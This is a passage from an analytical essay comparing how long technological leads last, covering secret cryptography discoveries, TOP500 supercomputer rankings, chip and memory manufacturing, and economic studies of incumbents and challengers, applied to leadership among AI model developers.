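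The state's share of that lead is less clear. Coppersmith credits a team at IBM, with technical advice from the NSA. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) quotes Dickie George, a senior NSA official who had helped evaluate DES, as saying "We had to change the S-boxes". If the NSA learned the attack from IBM, it was no further ahead than IBM, a private company that had agreed not to publish.

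The NSA's next known lead was much shorter. In 1993 the American government published SHA-0, a hash function the NSA had designed. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and it fails if someone can find two files with the same fingerprint, called a collision. The NSA soon announced that it had found a flaw, but didn't say what it was. The corrected version, SHA-1, came out in 1995 and added one small step that shifts some of the bits by one place. In August 1998, Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack that didn't work on SHA-1 but could find a collision in SHA-0 in about 2^61 steps, roughly 500,000 times fewer than the expected 2^80.

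The agency was therefore at least three years ahead, assuming it had found a similar attack. But it had designed and published the flawed version, so in 1993 it may not have been ahead.

Flame, spyware that researchers discovered on computers in the Middle East in 2012, used a collision attack on MD5, an older hash function. Its makers forged a certificate with the same MD5 fingerprint as a harmless-looking one that they got Microsoft's systems to sign. The signature was valid for both certificates, so Windows would accept Flame as a genuine Microsoft update. News reports attributed Flame to the United States and Israel, though neither government has confirmed this.

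Academic researchers forged a certificate with an MD5 collision in 2008, and the Flame malware's certificate dates from 2010. But when the cryptographer Marc Stevens examined Flame's certificate, he found that its makers had used an unpublished variant of the attack. They had perhaps two years' lead on that variant.

### Whether the agencies' advantage has shrunk

| Discovery | Insiders | Outsiders | Secret lead |
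|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA-type encryption | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | by 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |
| Key exchange | 1974 to August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months to almost 3 years |
| Flaw in SHA-0 | by 1995 | August 1998 | at least 3 years |
| Flame's collision attack | by 2010 | 2012 | about 2 years |

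The two most recent leads are short, plausibly because cryptographic expertise spread outside the NSA. According to Route Fifty's paraphrase, George said that the agency "basically had a monopoly" on serious cryptographic expertise when the government asked for a standard in 1972, and that DES ended the monopoly by giving outsiders a problem worth working on. He admitted that the NSA had badly underestimated how much the internet would help those outsiders work together.

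The dates don't show a steady decline, though. Williamson's lead, which lasted at most three years, began around the same time as the 16-year lead on differential cryptanalysis. Without the 16-year lead, there would be almost no trend. Half of the cases also come from a handful of colleagues at GCHQ working on one idea.

A bigger problem is that long leads among recent cases would still be secret, so the recent leads the public knows about have to be short. If an agency found an attack in 2015 and events followed the same timeline as differential cryptanalysis, outsiders would rediscover it in 2031 and the agency would admit in 2035 that it had known. Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (1996) reports that Shamir challenged Coppersmith to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since the 1970s. Coppersmith didn't answer. His silence is weak evidence either way,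 since someone with a duty of secrecy might refuse to answer whether or not he had found one.

The insiders also seem to have missed things. In 1993, the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, another attack on DES. It looks for sums of message bits, coded bits and key bits that are odd slightly more or less than half the time. Over enough messages, that small bias reveals part of the key. Schneier's *Differential and Linear Cryptanalysis* describes both attacks as statistical, since each needs a large amount of text encrypted with the same key. Matsui's attack needs only about 9 trillion messages, and the attacker has to know what they say but doesn't have to choose them.

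The designers of DES had seen the general danger, since one of the rules Coppersmith lists is that no output bit of an S-box should be close to a simple sum of its input bits. But DES resists linear cryptanalysis less well than it resists the attack they definitely knew about, which suggests that they hadn't worked out the full method. They could also have known about it and decided in 1974 that DES was safe enough because the attack needed 9 trillion messages. Ellis acknowledges that nobody at GCHQ anticipated a family of public-key methods based on the knapsack problem, which is to choose numbers from a list that add up to a given total. Most of those methods turned out to be weak, so GCHQ lost little by missing them.

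The agencies' advantage over outsiders has probably shrunk since the early 1970s, because academic cryptography barely existed then. It is much harder to say how large the advantage is now.

### Using these lags to judge AI leads

The time a rival takes to reach a milestone can be very different from the time the leader stays ahead. An American reached space 23 days after Gagarin, but the Soviet Union held the record for the longest crewed flight for 52 months, from April 1961 until Gemini 5 broke it in August 1965. OpenAI's lead after o1-preview also lasted longer than the 130 days DeepSeek took to match that model. Bostrom's median of 20 months is a lag between countries, so it is not directly comparable with the seven weeks that a single AI model typically spends in the lead.

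The lags in AI are short but not extraordinarily so. China's average lag of 7 months is at the bottom of the 7-to-26-month range for the superpower races, and its fastest catch-ups have taken about as long as the Americans took to launch a satellite after the Soviet Union did. This comparison makes the old races look slightly faster than they should, because Bostrom picked six famous milestones, whereas China's average includes every small improvement on an index.

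The number of competitors also affects the gap. Bostrom notes that if the finishing times of rival projects follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between first and second shrinks only slowly as more projects join, from 1.13 standard deviations with two projects to 0.67 with five and 0.54 with ten. An AI race among five equally strong developers should therefore have a gap about 40% smaller than a race between two superpowers with the same spread of finishing times. The gap between countries should not shrink if only two are really competing.

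Secret leads need the most caution, because the missing cases can differ in length from the known ones. Suppose an agency made ten discoveries in 2000, and outsiders needed five years to repeat half of them and forty years to repeat the rest. By 2026, the public could know of at most five of these leads, each five years long, but the average across all ten would be 22.5 years.

Selective disclosure can distort the record. Agencies have much more reason to publicise the times they were first than the times academics beat them. The known cases therefore probably understate how long the longest secret leads last and overstate how often insiders are ahead. The public learned of a 16-year lead in differential cryptanalysis only because outsiders found the attack and an insider later chose to write about it. The same distortion would apply to AI developers' unreleased models if the companies talked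 only about the impressive ones.

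## Lead changes in chips, memory and supercomputers

The title of world's fastest supercomputer has passed to a different machine 22 times since June 1993, and 14 of those changes moved it to a different country. The TOP500 project ranks supercomputers every June and November using High Performance Linpack (HPL), a test that measures how fast a machine solves a huge set of linear equations. Among records for computing hardware, this ranking is the most like an AI leaderboard because each machine gets one score and several countries compete.

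### Every number-one supercomputer

Most of the scores below come from TOP500's history of its leading machines. Scores are in gigaflops (GF, billions of calculations per second), teraflops (TF), petaflops (PF) and exaflops (EF), each unit a thousand times the last. The margin is how far a machine's score, when it took the lead, exceeded the latest score of the machine it displaced.

| First place from | Machine | Country | First score | Margin | Months in the lead |
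|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 1993 | CM-5 | United States | 59.7 GF | – | 5 |
| Nov 1993 | Numerical Wind Tunnel | Japan | 124.2 GF | 108% | 7 |
| Jun 1994 | Paragon XP/S 140 | United States | 143.4 GF | 15% | 5 |
| Nov 1994 | Numerical Wind Tunnel (upgraded) | Japan | 170 GF | 19% | 19 |
| Jun 1996 | SR2201 | Japan | 232.4 GF | 37% | 5 |
| Nov 1996 | CP-PACS | Japan | 368.2 GF | 58% | 7 |
| Jun 1997 | ASCI Red | United States | 1.07 TF | 190% | 41 |
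| Nov 2000 | ASCI White | United States | 4.94 TF | 108% | 19 |
| Jun 2002 | Earth Simulator | Japan | 35.9 TF | 396% | 29 |
| Nov 2004 | BlueGene/L | United States | 70.7 TF | 97% | 43 |
| Jun 2008 | Roadrunner | United States | 1.03 PF | 115% | 17 |
| Nov 2009 | Jaguar | United States | 1.76 PF | 60% | 12 |
| Nov 2010 | Tianhe-1A | China | 2.57 PF | 46% | 7 |
| Jun 2011 | K computer | Japan | 8.16 PF | 218% | 12 |
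| Jun 2012 | Sequoia | United States | 16.3 PF | 55% | 5 |
| Nov 2012 | Titan | United States | 17.6 PF | 8% | 7 |
| Jun 2013 | Tianhe-2 | China | 33.9 PF | 92% | 36 |
| Jun 2016 | Sunway TaihuLight | China | 93.0 PF | 175% | 24 |
| Jun 2018 | Summit | United States | 122.3 PF | 31% | 24 |
| Jun 2020 | Fugaku | Japan | 415.5 PF | 180% | 24 |
| Jun 2022 | Frontier | United States | 1.10 EF | 149% | 29 |
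| Nov 2024 | El Capitan | United States | 1.74 EF | 29% | 19 |
| Jun 2026 | LineShine | China | 2.20 EF | 22% | 5, unfinished |

The median finished spell in the lead is 18 months for a machine and two years for a country. The United States has had the longest spell of any country, six years from 2004 to 2010, and has led on 38 of the 68 lists. Japan has led on 17 and China on 13.

A few margins depend on which score is used. TOP500's history puts the SR2201 at 232.4 gigaflops, but the November 1996 list (TOP500 (1996)) has it at 220.4, which would cut its margin from 37% to 30%. El Capitan's 29% margin is over Frontier's newer TOP500 score of 1.353 exaflops. Over Frontier's earlier score of 1.206, it would be 44%. For ASCI White's margin, the table uses ASCI Red's final score of 2.379 teraflops, which comes from the unofficial table *Fastest supercomputer by year*.

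In half of the changes of leading AI model up to June 2026, OpenAI replaced its own model. Supercomputer builders have taken first place from their own machines only three times (Hitachi in 1996, IBM in 2008 and HPE in 2024), while the lead has passed from one builder to another 19 times. Governments buy most of these supercomputers one at a time, and the winner of one contract may have nothing comparable to sell until the next.

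### Why some machines led for years

A large margin on arrival helps a supercomputer keep first place, but upgrades can matter more. Between 1993 and 2013, the top score doubled about every 12.5 months. The Earth Simulator arrived almost five times as fast as ASCI White, equal to 29 months of progress at that rate, and stayed in first place for 29 months. BlueGene/L arrived only about a year ahead, but it led for 43 months because its owners upgraded it three times, to almost seven times its original speed. The K computer arrived 21 months ahead by the same measure but lost the lead after 12 months.

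Supercomputer spells are longer than AI spells partly because TOP500 counts the same leader when a laboratory adds processors to the fastest machine, whereas Epoch AI counts a new leader when OpenAI improves on its own best model. Leading supercomputers have beaten their own scores at least 14 times. Including those improvements would raise the number of changes to at least 36, or about one every 11 months. That is still far slower than the median of seven weeks for AI models.

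Spells at number one have lengthened as progress has slowed. The 16 leaders before June 2013 held the top spot for 15 months on average, and the six finished spells since then averaged 26 months. The doubling time of the top score also roughly doubled, to 26 months. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* finds that growth across the list began slowing in 2008, and attributes this to the end of Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power. *Green HPC* (2024) estimates an average doubling time of 1.87 years (about 22 months) for sustained performance, compared with the 16 months implied by the first and last number-one scores. Both figures are shorter than the doubling time since 2013, so they would mislead someone forecasting the next change if growth stays that slow.

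The lag between countries is also long. American machines were the first listed at one teraflop, one petaflop and one exaflop. Another country's machine reached one teraflop three years later and one petaflop two years later. Germany's JUPITER Booster was the first machine outside the United States to reach one exaflop, 41 months after the American one (TOP500, 2025). China's average lag in AI is much shorter, at seven months, though the exaflop comparison is doubtful because Chinese supercomputers are missing from the list.

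### Machines and changes the list misses

The TOP500 list comes out twice a year, so it cannot show a lead that begins and ends between editions. If Epoch AI had published its index only on 1 June and 15 November each year, its seven editions from June 2023 to June 2026 would have shown five changes of leading model instead of 16. OpenAI would have been first in every edition, and none of the eight changes between developers would have appeared. No lead in the TOP500 record can be shorter than five months, so the median lead of 18 months would probably be shorter if operators reported scores as soon as they had them.

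HPL is also a narrow test. It uses 64-bit arithmetic, which physical simulations often need, while AI developers save time and energy by using less precise numbers. LineShine leads on HPL and on HPCG, a test that depends more on moving data. On HPL-MxP, which allows lower precision, it comes fourth with 7.92 exaflops. TOP500 attributes that weaker result to a design with only general-purpose processors and no accelerators, the chips that speed up AI calculations.

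Missing entries are the biggest problem. Until June 2026, the fastest Chinese machine on the list was TaihuLight, from 2016. The United States passed its score in June 2018, so the look-up method used earlier for AI models would have put China almost seven and a half years behind in November 2025, seven months before China took the lead.

China was already building much faster machines but not submitting them to the TOP500. Data Center Dynamics reports estimates of 1.05 sustained exaflops for Sunway OceanLight, completed in 2021, and 1.3 for Tianhe-3. Jack Dongarra, a founder of the list, told the South China Morning Post (*No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*) that he had received no benchmark results from either machine, so their performance "remains a mystery".

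If those estimates are right and both machines had entered by June 2022, OceanLight would have replaced Fugaku in June 2021, Frontier would never have led, and China would have kept first place until El Capitan in November 2024. A record can therefore have nearly the right number of lead changes and still be badly wrong about who was ahead. In this case, the count would rise only from 22 to 23 by machine and from 14 to 15 by country, but the US lead that began in 2022 would instead begin in November 2024, shrinking from four years to 19 months.

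The Express Tribune (2026) links China's withdrawal to American export controls. Experts it cites thought LineShine's entry showed that China wanted recognition for its chip design. Sun Yat-sen University, whose team led the project, publicised the result in *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026). Submission to the TOP500 is voluntary, so a country can choose to appear only when it expects to win. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* says that the American supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois boycotts the list too.

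Large technology companies leave most of their AI clusters off the list as well. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told The Express Tribune that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if those companies submitted their systems. His claim is plausible given the size of their data centres. According to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*, Epoch AI estimates that the two largest have the computing power of 2.1 million Nvidia H100 chips between them. JUPITER reached one exaflop with about 23,500 processors of the same generation, roughly a ninetieth as many. But a cluster built for AI would not necessarily run HPL efficiently across all its chips, and nobody outside the companies has the scores needed to check his claim.

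*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the United States has most of the world's AI supercomputer performance, with China second. Its dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the total, but the American lead fits what is known about the largest sites. In late 2026, China leads the TOP500, while the United States very probably leads in computing for AI.

AI demand may also be keeping LineShine in first place. The top ten did not change in November 2026, and TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems on the list, the fewest ever. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* reports that total performance had grown 4.4% since June, a pace at which doubling would take eight years. TOP500 attributes the slowdown to shortages of memory and other components, which AI companies are buying, rather than to a lack of technical progress. A machine can stay in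 first place longer because rivals can't get parts, even if they know how to build a faster one.

### Chip manufacturing from 45 nm to 2 nm

In chip manufacturing, leads last much longer. Intel was ahead in 2007 and stayed ahead for at least nine years. Taiwan's TSMC, which makes chips designed by other companies, has been ahead since 2018.

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process, or *node*, after a length in nanometres (nm). The number was once the size of a real transistor feature, but it is now a marketing label, and nothing on a 3 nm chip needs to measure 3 nm. Intel's 10 nm process packed transistors about as tightly as TSMC's 7 nm process.

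Transistor density is a better measure, although it depends on which circuits an engineer counts, since some pack more tightly than others. In 2017, Intel's Mark Bohr proposed a weighted average of two standard building blocks, a small logic gate (NAND) and a larger circuit that stores one bit (a flip-flop):

density = 0.6 × (transistors in the gate / its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in the flip-flop / its area)

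The table gives the approximate year each company started volume production, with estimated density in millions of transistors per square millimetre in brackets. Companies define volume production differently, and the density estimates are not perfectly comparable between companies.

| Generation | Intel | TSMC | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 or 40 nm | 2007 (3.3) | 2008 | 2009 |
| 32 or 28 nm | 2009 (7.5) | 2011 | 2011 |
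| 22 or 20 nm | 2011 (15) | 2014 | 2014 |
| 16 or 14 nm | 2014 (37.5) | 2015 (29) | 2015 (33) |
| 10 nm at TSMC and Samsung | – | 2017 (52.5) | 2016 (52) |
| 7 nm, or Intel's 10 nm | 2019 (101) | 2018 (91) | 2018 (95) |
| 5 nm, or Intel 4 | 2023 | 2020 (171) | 2020 (127) |
| 3 nm, or Intel 3 | 2024 | 2022 | 2022 |
| 2 nm, or Intel 18A | 2025 (238) | 2025 (313) | 2025 (231) |

Intel had its largest lead at 22 nm. The company began volume production in 2011, about three years before TSMC or Samsung reached 20 nm. Its 22 nm chips also used a new type of transistor, the FinFET, which has a raised fin that lets the gate control the current from three sides, reducing leakage. Neither rival produced FinFETs in volume until 2015.

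Intel ran into trouble with its 10 nm process, planned for about 2016. It tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, a bigger step than usual, and had to draw the finest lines in several passes because it was not using the newest lithography machines. Too many of the chips came out faulty. Intel shipped a few in 2018 but did not reach volume production until 2019. By then TSMC had been making 7 nm chips in volume for a year.

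The number of lead changes depends on how large an advantage counts. If a new leader must be at least 20% denser, the lead changed twice, when Samsung passed Intel in 2016 and when TSMC passed Samsung in 2018. With no minimum margin, it changed at least four times, because Samsung retook the lead with a 7 nm process about 4% denser than TSMC's, and TSMC soon took it back with an improved version. These density estimates are too rough to trust a 4% difference. Samsung's 2016 lead is also debatable, because it used its 10 nm process for phone chips while Intel's older process still made faster transistors. Most accounts therefore have Intel losing the lead directly to TSMC around 2018.

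Defining the leader as the first company to reach a node name, such as 3 nm, would give yet another answer. Samsung announced 3 nm production in June 2022, six months before TSMC, but by most estimates its process was less dense than TSMC's.

All three companies have been making 2 nm or equivalent chips since late 2025. The densities in the table's last row are estimates that the analysis firm TechInsights published before production began. TSMC's is about 30% higher than Intel's, though TechInsights thought Intel's 18A process might produce faster transistors. Intel's next process, 14A, was not due before 2027, so TSMC was still ahead on density in late 2026, while Intel was arguably competitive on speed. Customers pay for working chips in large numbers rather than for density, and Intel's original failure was that it could not make enough of them.

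Followers took about one to five years to match the leader's density. Samsung took roughly two years to match Intel's 14 nm process. Intel took a year to match the density of TSMC's 7 nm process and five years to match that of TSMC's 5 nm process.

### Memory chips

Memory chips have had even longer leads, at least in sales. DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, became a large business after Intel launched its 1103 chip in 1970. American companies led sales through the 1970s, Japanese companies overtook them around 1982, and South Korean companies overtook the Japanese around 1998. Sales figures from the early years are rough, so these dates could be wrong by a year or two.

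Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in 1992, but South Korea did not overtake Japan until about six years later, because several large Japanese companies together still sold more than the Korean ones. Samsung kept first place for 33 years.

SK Hynix, another Korean company, overtook Samsung in DRAM revenue in the first quarter of 2025. The research firm Counterpoint estimated their shares at 36% and 34%. SK Hynix took the lead because of its sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips joined by thousands of vertical connections. HBM sits beside an AI processor and supplies it with data quickly. SK Hynix had made the first HBM in 2013 and was the main supplier to Nvidia, which dominates AI chips. HBM sells for much more than ordinary memory, so SK Hynix could lead in revenue while making fewer bits of DRAM than Samsung.

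SK Hynix led in revenue for nine months, but Samsung had retaken the lead by the last quarter of 2025, when shortages raised the price of ordinary DRAM.

The technical lead changed hands at different times from the sales lead. SK Hynix was ahead in HBM well before 2025. It began mass-producing 12-layer stacks of the HBM3E generation in September 2024, and Samsung's equivalent reportedly passed Nvidia's tests a year later. In ordinary DRAM, the American company Micron announced the first shipments of two new process generations, in 2021 and 2022, while ranking third in sales. SK Hynix announced the next one first, in 2024. Samsung's factories, costs and customers kept it first in sales for 33 years, even when a competitor was technically ahead.

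The AI rankings earlier in this comparison measure capability, so HBM and chip density are better precedents than Samsung's sales for how long a company would stay on top of them.

### The three technologies compared

Doubling times are for the fastest machine's score in supercomputers, transistor density in chip processes, and bits per chip in DRAM. The chip process figures use the 20% margin.

| Measure and holder type | Holder | Period | Changes | Median finished spell | Typical lag | Doubling time |
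|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer speed, by machine | LineShine | 1993–2026 | 22 | 18 months | – | 16 months |
| Supercomputer speed, by country | China | 1993–2026 | 14 | 2 years | 3 years | 16 months |
| Chip density, by company | TSMC | 2007–2026 | 2 | only two: over 9 years, and 18 months | 1 to 5 years | 33 months |
| DRAM revenue, by company | Samsung | 1992–2025 | 2 | only two: 33 years, and 9 months | 1 year in HBM | 41 months |
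| DRAM revenue, by country | South Korea | 1970–2025 | 2 | 14 years | – | 25 months |

Seven weeks is short by any of these standards, partly because the fields move at different speeds. The number of lead changes also depends on how easily newcomers can compete. A government that wants the fastest supercomputer can buy more processors, while a company that wants the best chip process needs factories costing tens of billions of dollars and years of practice at running them. Training a leading AI model is also expensive, but developers can rent the computers, so supercomputers are a closer comparison for AI than chip processes are.

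State programmes ended most of the long national leads in supercomputing. Japan's Earth Simulator ended five years of American leadership in 2002, and a machine from China's National University of Defense Technology ended a six-year American lead in 2010. The American government ended China's five-year lead in 2018 with Summit, a project it had announced in 2014. Japan's memory industry also had help from a state programme, a joint research project on advanced chips that the government and five companies ran from 1976 to 1980. Japan took the lead in DRAM shortly afterwards. It later lost that lead to Korean companies that kept building factories through downturns and made cheap chips suited to the growing personal computer market.

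Intel's lead ended because one process step went wrong, and Samsung's ended because a new product became valuable faster than Samsung could make a good version of it. These changes were harder to foresee than Summit's rise to first place, since Summit had been announced almost four years earlier. Intel itself kept promising 10 nm chips that arrived years late. Samsung had been selling HBM for years before 2025, but it could not have known in 2013 that AI would turn a small, expensive line of memory into the most profitable part of the market.

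Even an announced challenger can arrive late. The American government expected Aurora to reach an exaflop in 2021, but Aurora reached that speed in 2024, two years after Frontier, and has never led the TOP500 list. LineShine, by contrast, took first place the first time it appeared on the list.

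## What studies of industries say about overtaking

A company that leads its industry usually has more money for research than its challengers, but it may have less to gain from a discovery because it already makes a good profit. Economists have built some models in which the leader stays ahead and others in which it falls behind. They have tested these ideas on disk drives, mainframe computers and everyday goods such as beer and margarine.

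### The incumbent's incentives

Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between what a firm can earn if it invests in research and what it can earn if it doesn't. In an example with invented profits, an incumbent whose monopoly earns it 10 a year and a challenger with no product yet are working on the same improvement.

| Who makes the discovery | Incumbent's yearly profit | Challenger's yearly profit |
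|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 |
| Incumbent | 12 | 0 |
| Challenger | 4 | 5 |

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that the incumbent will outspend the challenger. In their model, research is predictable and the patent goes to the firm that spends more. The incumbent earns 12 if it wins the patent and 4 if it loses, so the patent is worth 8 to it. The challenger earns 5 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it will spend at most 5. The incumbent has more at stake because competition reduces total profit from the 12 a monopolist would earn to the 9 the two firms would earn together.

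Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, reached the opposite conclusion by treating research as uncertain. Suppose that if the incumbent doesn't make the discovery, there is a 20% chance that the challenger will, and otherwise nobody will. Without the discovery, the incumbent's expected profit is then 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.8, so the discovery is worth only 3.2 to the incumbent but still 5 to the challenger. Most of what the incumbent would earn from the discovery replaces profit it already has, so it invests less, and the challenger is more likely to get the patent.

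With these profits, the two firms have equal incentives when the challenger's chance is 50%. If the discovery is large enough to make the old product worthless, the winner gets 12 and the loser gets nothing. The incumbent then never has more to gain than the challenger, and it has a third as much to gain when the challenger's chance is 20%. *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025) likewise notes that the motive to pre-empt a rival is strongest when the innovation leaves the old product some value.

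Two other papers complicate the choice. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, pointed out that firms can sell patents. A challenger that is better at research would win the race and sell the patent to the incumbent, for whom it is worth 8 instead of 5. The technical lead would change hands, but the incumbent would keep the market. Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, showed that an incumbent that commits to its research budget first will invest more than any outsider, provided that anyone can enter the race. If the incumbent cuts its research, new entrants make up the difference and its old profits disappear just as soon, so it gains nothing by holding back to protect them.

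### Pulling away and leapfrogging

In these examples, the discovery is a single event, but most technology races have many steps. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) groups the earlier models by their assumptions about past work.

In a "memoryless" race, a firm that has been trying for ten years is no more likely to succeed tomorrow than one that started today, so no firm can be ahead. In a multistage race, each firm has to complete the same series of steps. If the time the steps take is predictable, a firm that is even slightly behind gives up immediately because it knows it will lose. If the time is partly random, the follower continues but spends less than the leader, and the gap tends to grow.

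A follower has more reason to stay in the race if it can overtake the leader before the leader has time to respond. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, this possibility determines whether there is real competition or the leader has already won.

Doraszelski's own model gives past work some value without making it decisive:

rate of discovery = λ × current effort + γ × (accumulated knowledge)^ψ

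Here λ measures how useful current effort is, γ measures how useful past work is, and ψ determines whether extra knowledge becomes more or less useful as it builds up. Knowledge can also decay, for example because staff leave. Suppose λ is 0.1, γ is 0.05 and ψ is 1, and the leader has 4 units of knowledge while the follower has 1. If both make an effort of 1, the leader's rate is 0.30 and the follower's is 0.15. The follower would need an effort of 2.5 to match the leader's rate.

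Doraszelski found that firms tend to reduce their effort as their knowledge grows, because that knowledge keeps improving their chances of making the discovery without further spending. The follower eventually works harder than the leader, although it may work less hard early on if ψ is above 1. But this doesn't guarantee that it will overtake. In the example, a follower that doubles its effort is still less likely than the leader to make the discovery.

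Which of these outcomes a model predicts depends on how much of the leader's path it assumes a follower has to repeat. Leaders tend to pull away if followers must complete every step themselves, but a follower that can copy most of the steps, or skip them with a new method, can overtake the leader.

A follower may not want to leapfrog the leader. *Technological Races in Global Industries* (Gottinger, 2001) distinguishes firms that try to take the lead from firms that are content to stay close to it. Gottinger expects more leapfrogging when being first pays far better than being a close second. A firm with a safe local market or many other products may decide that first place isn't worth the cost.

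### Disk drives and mainframes

Disk-drive makers competed on how much data they could fit on a disk, so it is fairly easy to tell who was ahead. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, used data from this industry to test whether a firm's position affected its decision to innovate. Firms behind the leader innovated more, as Reinganum had predicted, even after Lerner allowed for financing constraints, technological opportunity and firm turnover. The effect was weaker where firms made drives for their own use and where there were many entrants.

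*Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility* (Franco and Filson, 2000) reports that in Lerner's data for the 1970s and 1980s, firms close behind the leaders tended to catch up, while firms further back were more likely to leave the industry.

Carroll, McKendrick and colleagues studied the whole history of the industry and also found that each year's leaders were less likely to innovate the next year than the firms right behind them. But laggards survived longer than one would expect in a winner-take-all race. Simple random growth that favoured the leaders on average could explain much of the pattern, and the researchers had little success explaining it by strategy.

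Khanna (1995) studied new mainframes in *Racing behavior technological evolution in the high-end computer industry*. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites his results alongside Lerner's as evidence that challengers have more incentive to innovate than firms defending a lead. Iansiti and Khanna (1995), in *Technological Evolution, System Architecture and the Obsolescence of Firm Capabilities*, found that mainframe performance improved gradually for customers while the underlying components changed abruptly, often making a manufacturer's existing skills obsolete. A performance index can therefore rise smoothly even when a leader is most vulnerable.

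These results show who brings out the next improvement but don't directly measure how long a leader stays ahead. *An empirical study of technological leadership* (2013) similarly criticizes the mainframe and disk-drive studies for examining new products but not whether the same firms keep innovating.

Lerner's test can be roughly repeated for AI using the model releases counted earlier. Between the release of Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI was behind for about 24 weeks and set four records on the Epoch Capabilities Index in that time, one every six weeks. It was ahead for about 95 weeks and set eight, one every twelve weeks. It therefore set records about twice as often when it was behind, as Lerner's result would predict.

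That doesn't prove that OpenAI tried harder. Rivals tended to pass it when it hadn't released a better model for a while, so its next one was probably almost ready. Counting from GPT-4, the developer already in the lead set eight of the 16 new records. The data fit the explanation that a strong developer sometimes gets overtaken between releases at least as well as the explanation that a leader relaxes.

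### When a new kind of product arrives

Clayton Christensen's *Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993) became the basis for the best-known theory of why leading firms lose their position. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he described how drives shrank from 14 inches to 8, then 5.25 and 3.5. Each smaller format at first held too little data for the leaders' main customers but suited a new market, such as minicomputers or desktop computers, and then improved until the old customers wanted it too. Two-thirds of the established makers of 14-inch drives never introduced an 8-inch model. Of the 17 firms in the industry in 1976, all but IBM had failed or sold their disk-drive business by 1995.

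Critics have questioned Christensen's cases and his theory. In a 2014 *New Yorker* article, the historian Jill Lepore pointed out that Seagate, which Christensen presented as a victim of the 3.5-inch drive, was the largest company in the industry in 1997. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked experts about 77 of Christensen's examples for *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (2015) and found that only seven fitted all four parts of his theory. High turnover is also weak evidence that leaders have a special problem, since most of the newcomers failed too.

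*Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (Sood and Tellis, 2005) tested the related belief that a new technology starts out worse than the old one, passes it once and stays ahead. The study followed 14 technologies in four markets, including printers and monitors. Performance usually stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, and rival technologies sometimes overtook each other more than once or not at all. The results show that an older technology can regain the lead after a new one passes it, but they don't measure how long a company's lead lasts, because the study compared technologies rather than companies.

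The age of a product generation may explain some of the conflicting evidence. In data on disk drives from 1977 to 1997, *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* found support for a model in which small firms sell their own innovations when a generation is young but license them once it is mature, and leadership in mature generations persists.

### How long market leaders last

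Leads in sales usually last much longer. Kato and Honjo (2009) found in *The persistence of market leadership* that the companies leading Japanese manufacturing industries in 1975 kept first place for 20 years on average, and longer in industries that need a lot of capital.

Chance alone can produce long leads, so a twenty-year lead is not necessarily evidence of a lasting advantage. If two equally matched firms start level and their market shares drift at random, there is an even chance that neither will pass the other in the second half of any period, however long, because one firm has often drifted too far ahead by then.

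Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the 'Persistence of Leadership' Debate*, used this kind of random drift as a benchmark. He collected up to 25 years of market shares for 45 Japanese industries and simulated how often the second-largest firm should overtake the largest. Starting from the fifth year, he found 11 overtakings in the next 15 years, fewer than the 14.7 he expected but within the 95% range of 9.4 to 18.9. Two of the four starting years he tried gave results outside the range.

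Sutton also looked at 18 industries in which the top two firms had already swapped places. If the drift was random, the firms should have swapped again in nine of those industries during the second half of the remaining period. They did so in only five, and random drift would produce a result that low with a probability of 4.8%. In the published version, Sutton (2007) concludes that leads last longer than chance would produce in at least some industries. The difference is modest, and he warns that it is an average of very different industries.

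His cases show that quick copying shortens a lead in performance but can help the biggest seller keep its lead in market share. Margarine companies constantly introduced new products, but they copied each other so quickly that their shares hardly changed. Makers of cash registers, by contrast, took turns gaining a technical advantage, and their market shares moved sharply. In the beer industry, a burst of new packaging in the late 1970s had little effect on shares. But when Asahi launched a "dry" beer in the 1980s, its rivals were slow to respond, and it rose from fourth place to second.

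Profit is a separate measure, because a company can sell the most and still earn little. Sutton notes that Dennis Mueller, who studied how long firms keep unusually high profit rates, admitted that calling those rates persistent was a subjective judgement. The disk-drive and mainframe studies are the closer match for AI capability, while the Japanese studies are more useful for forecasting which company will have the most customers.

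### Conditions that lengthen or shorten a lead in AI

The only source here that applies this literature to AI is *Is AI like disk drives*, a forum discussion with no data. One commenter suggests that a small gap between the leader and its rivals leads to a close race, while a large one gives the leader something like a monopoly, though nobody knows how large the gap must be. There is better evidence on the individual conditions.

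- Secrecy should lengthen a lead, but it only works until someone else finds the method and publishes it. OpenAI revealed little about how it trained its first reasoning models and hid their full reasoning from users. DeepSeek still matched o1-preview in 130 days. It then released its model's weights and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), so other developers no longer needed OpenAI's secret.

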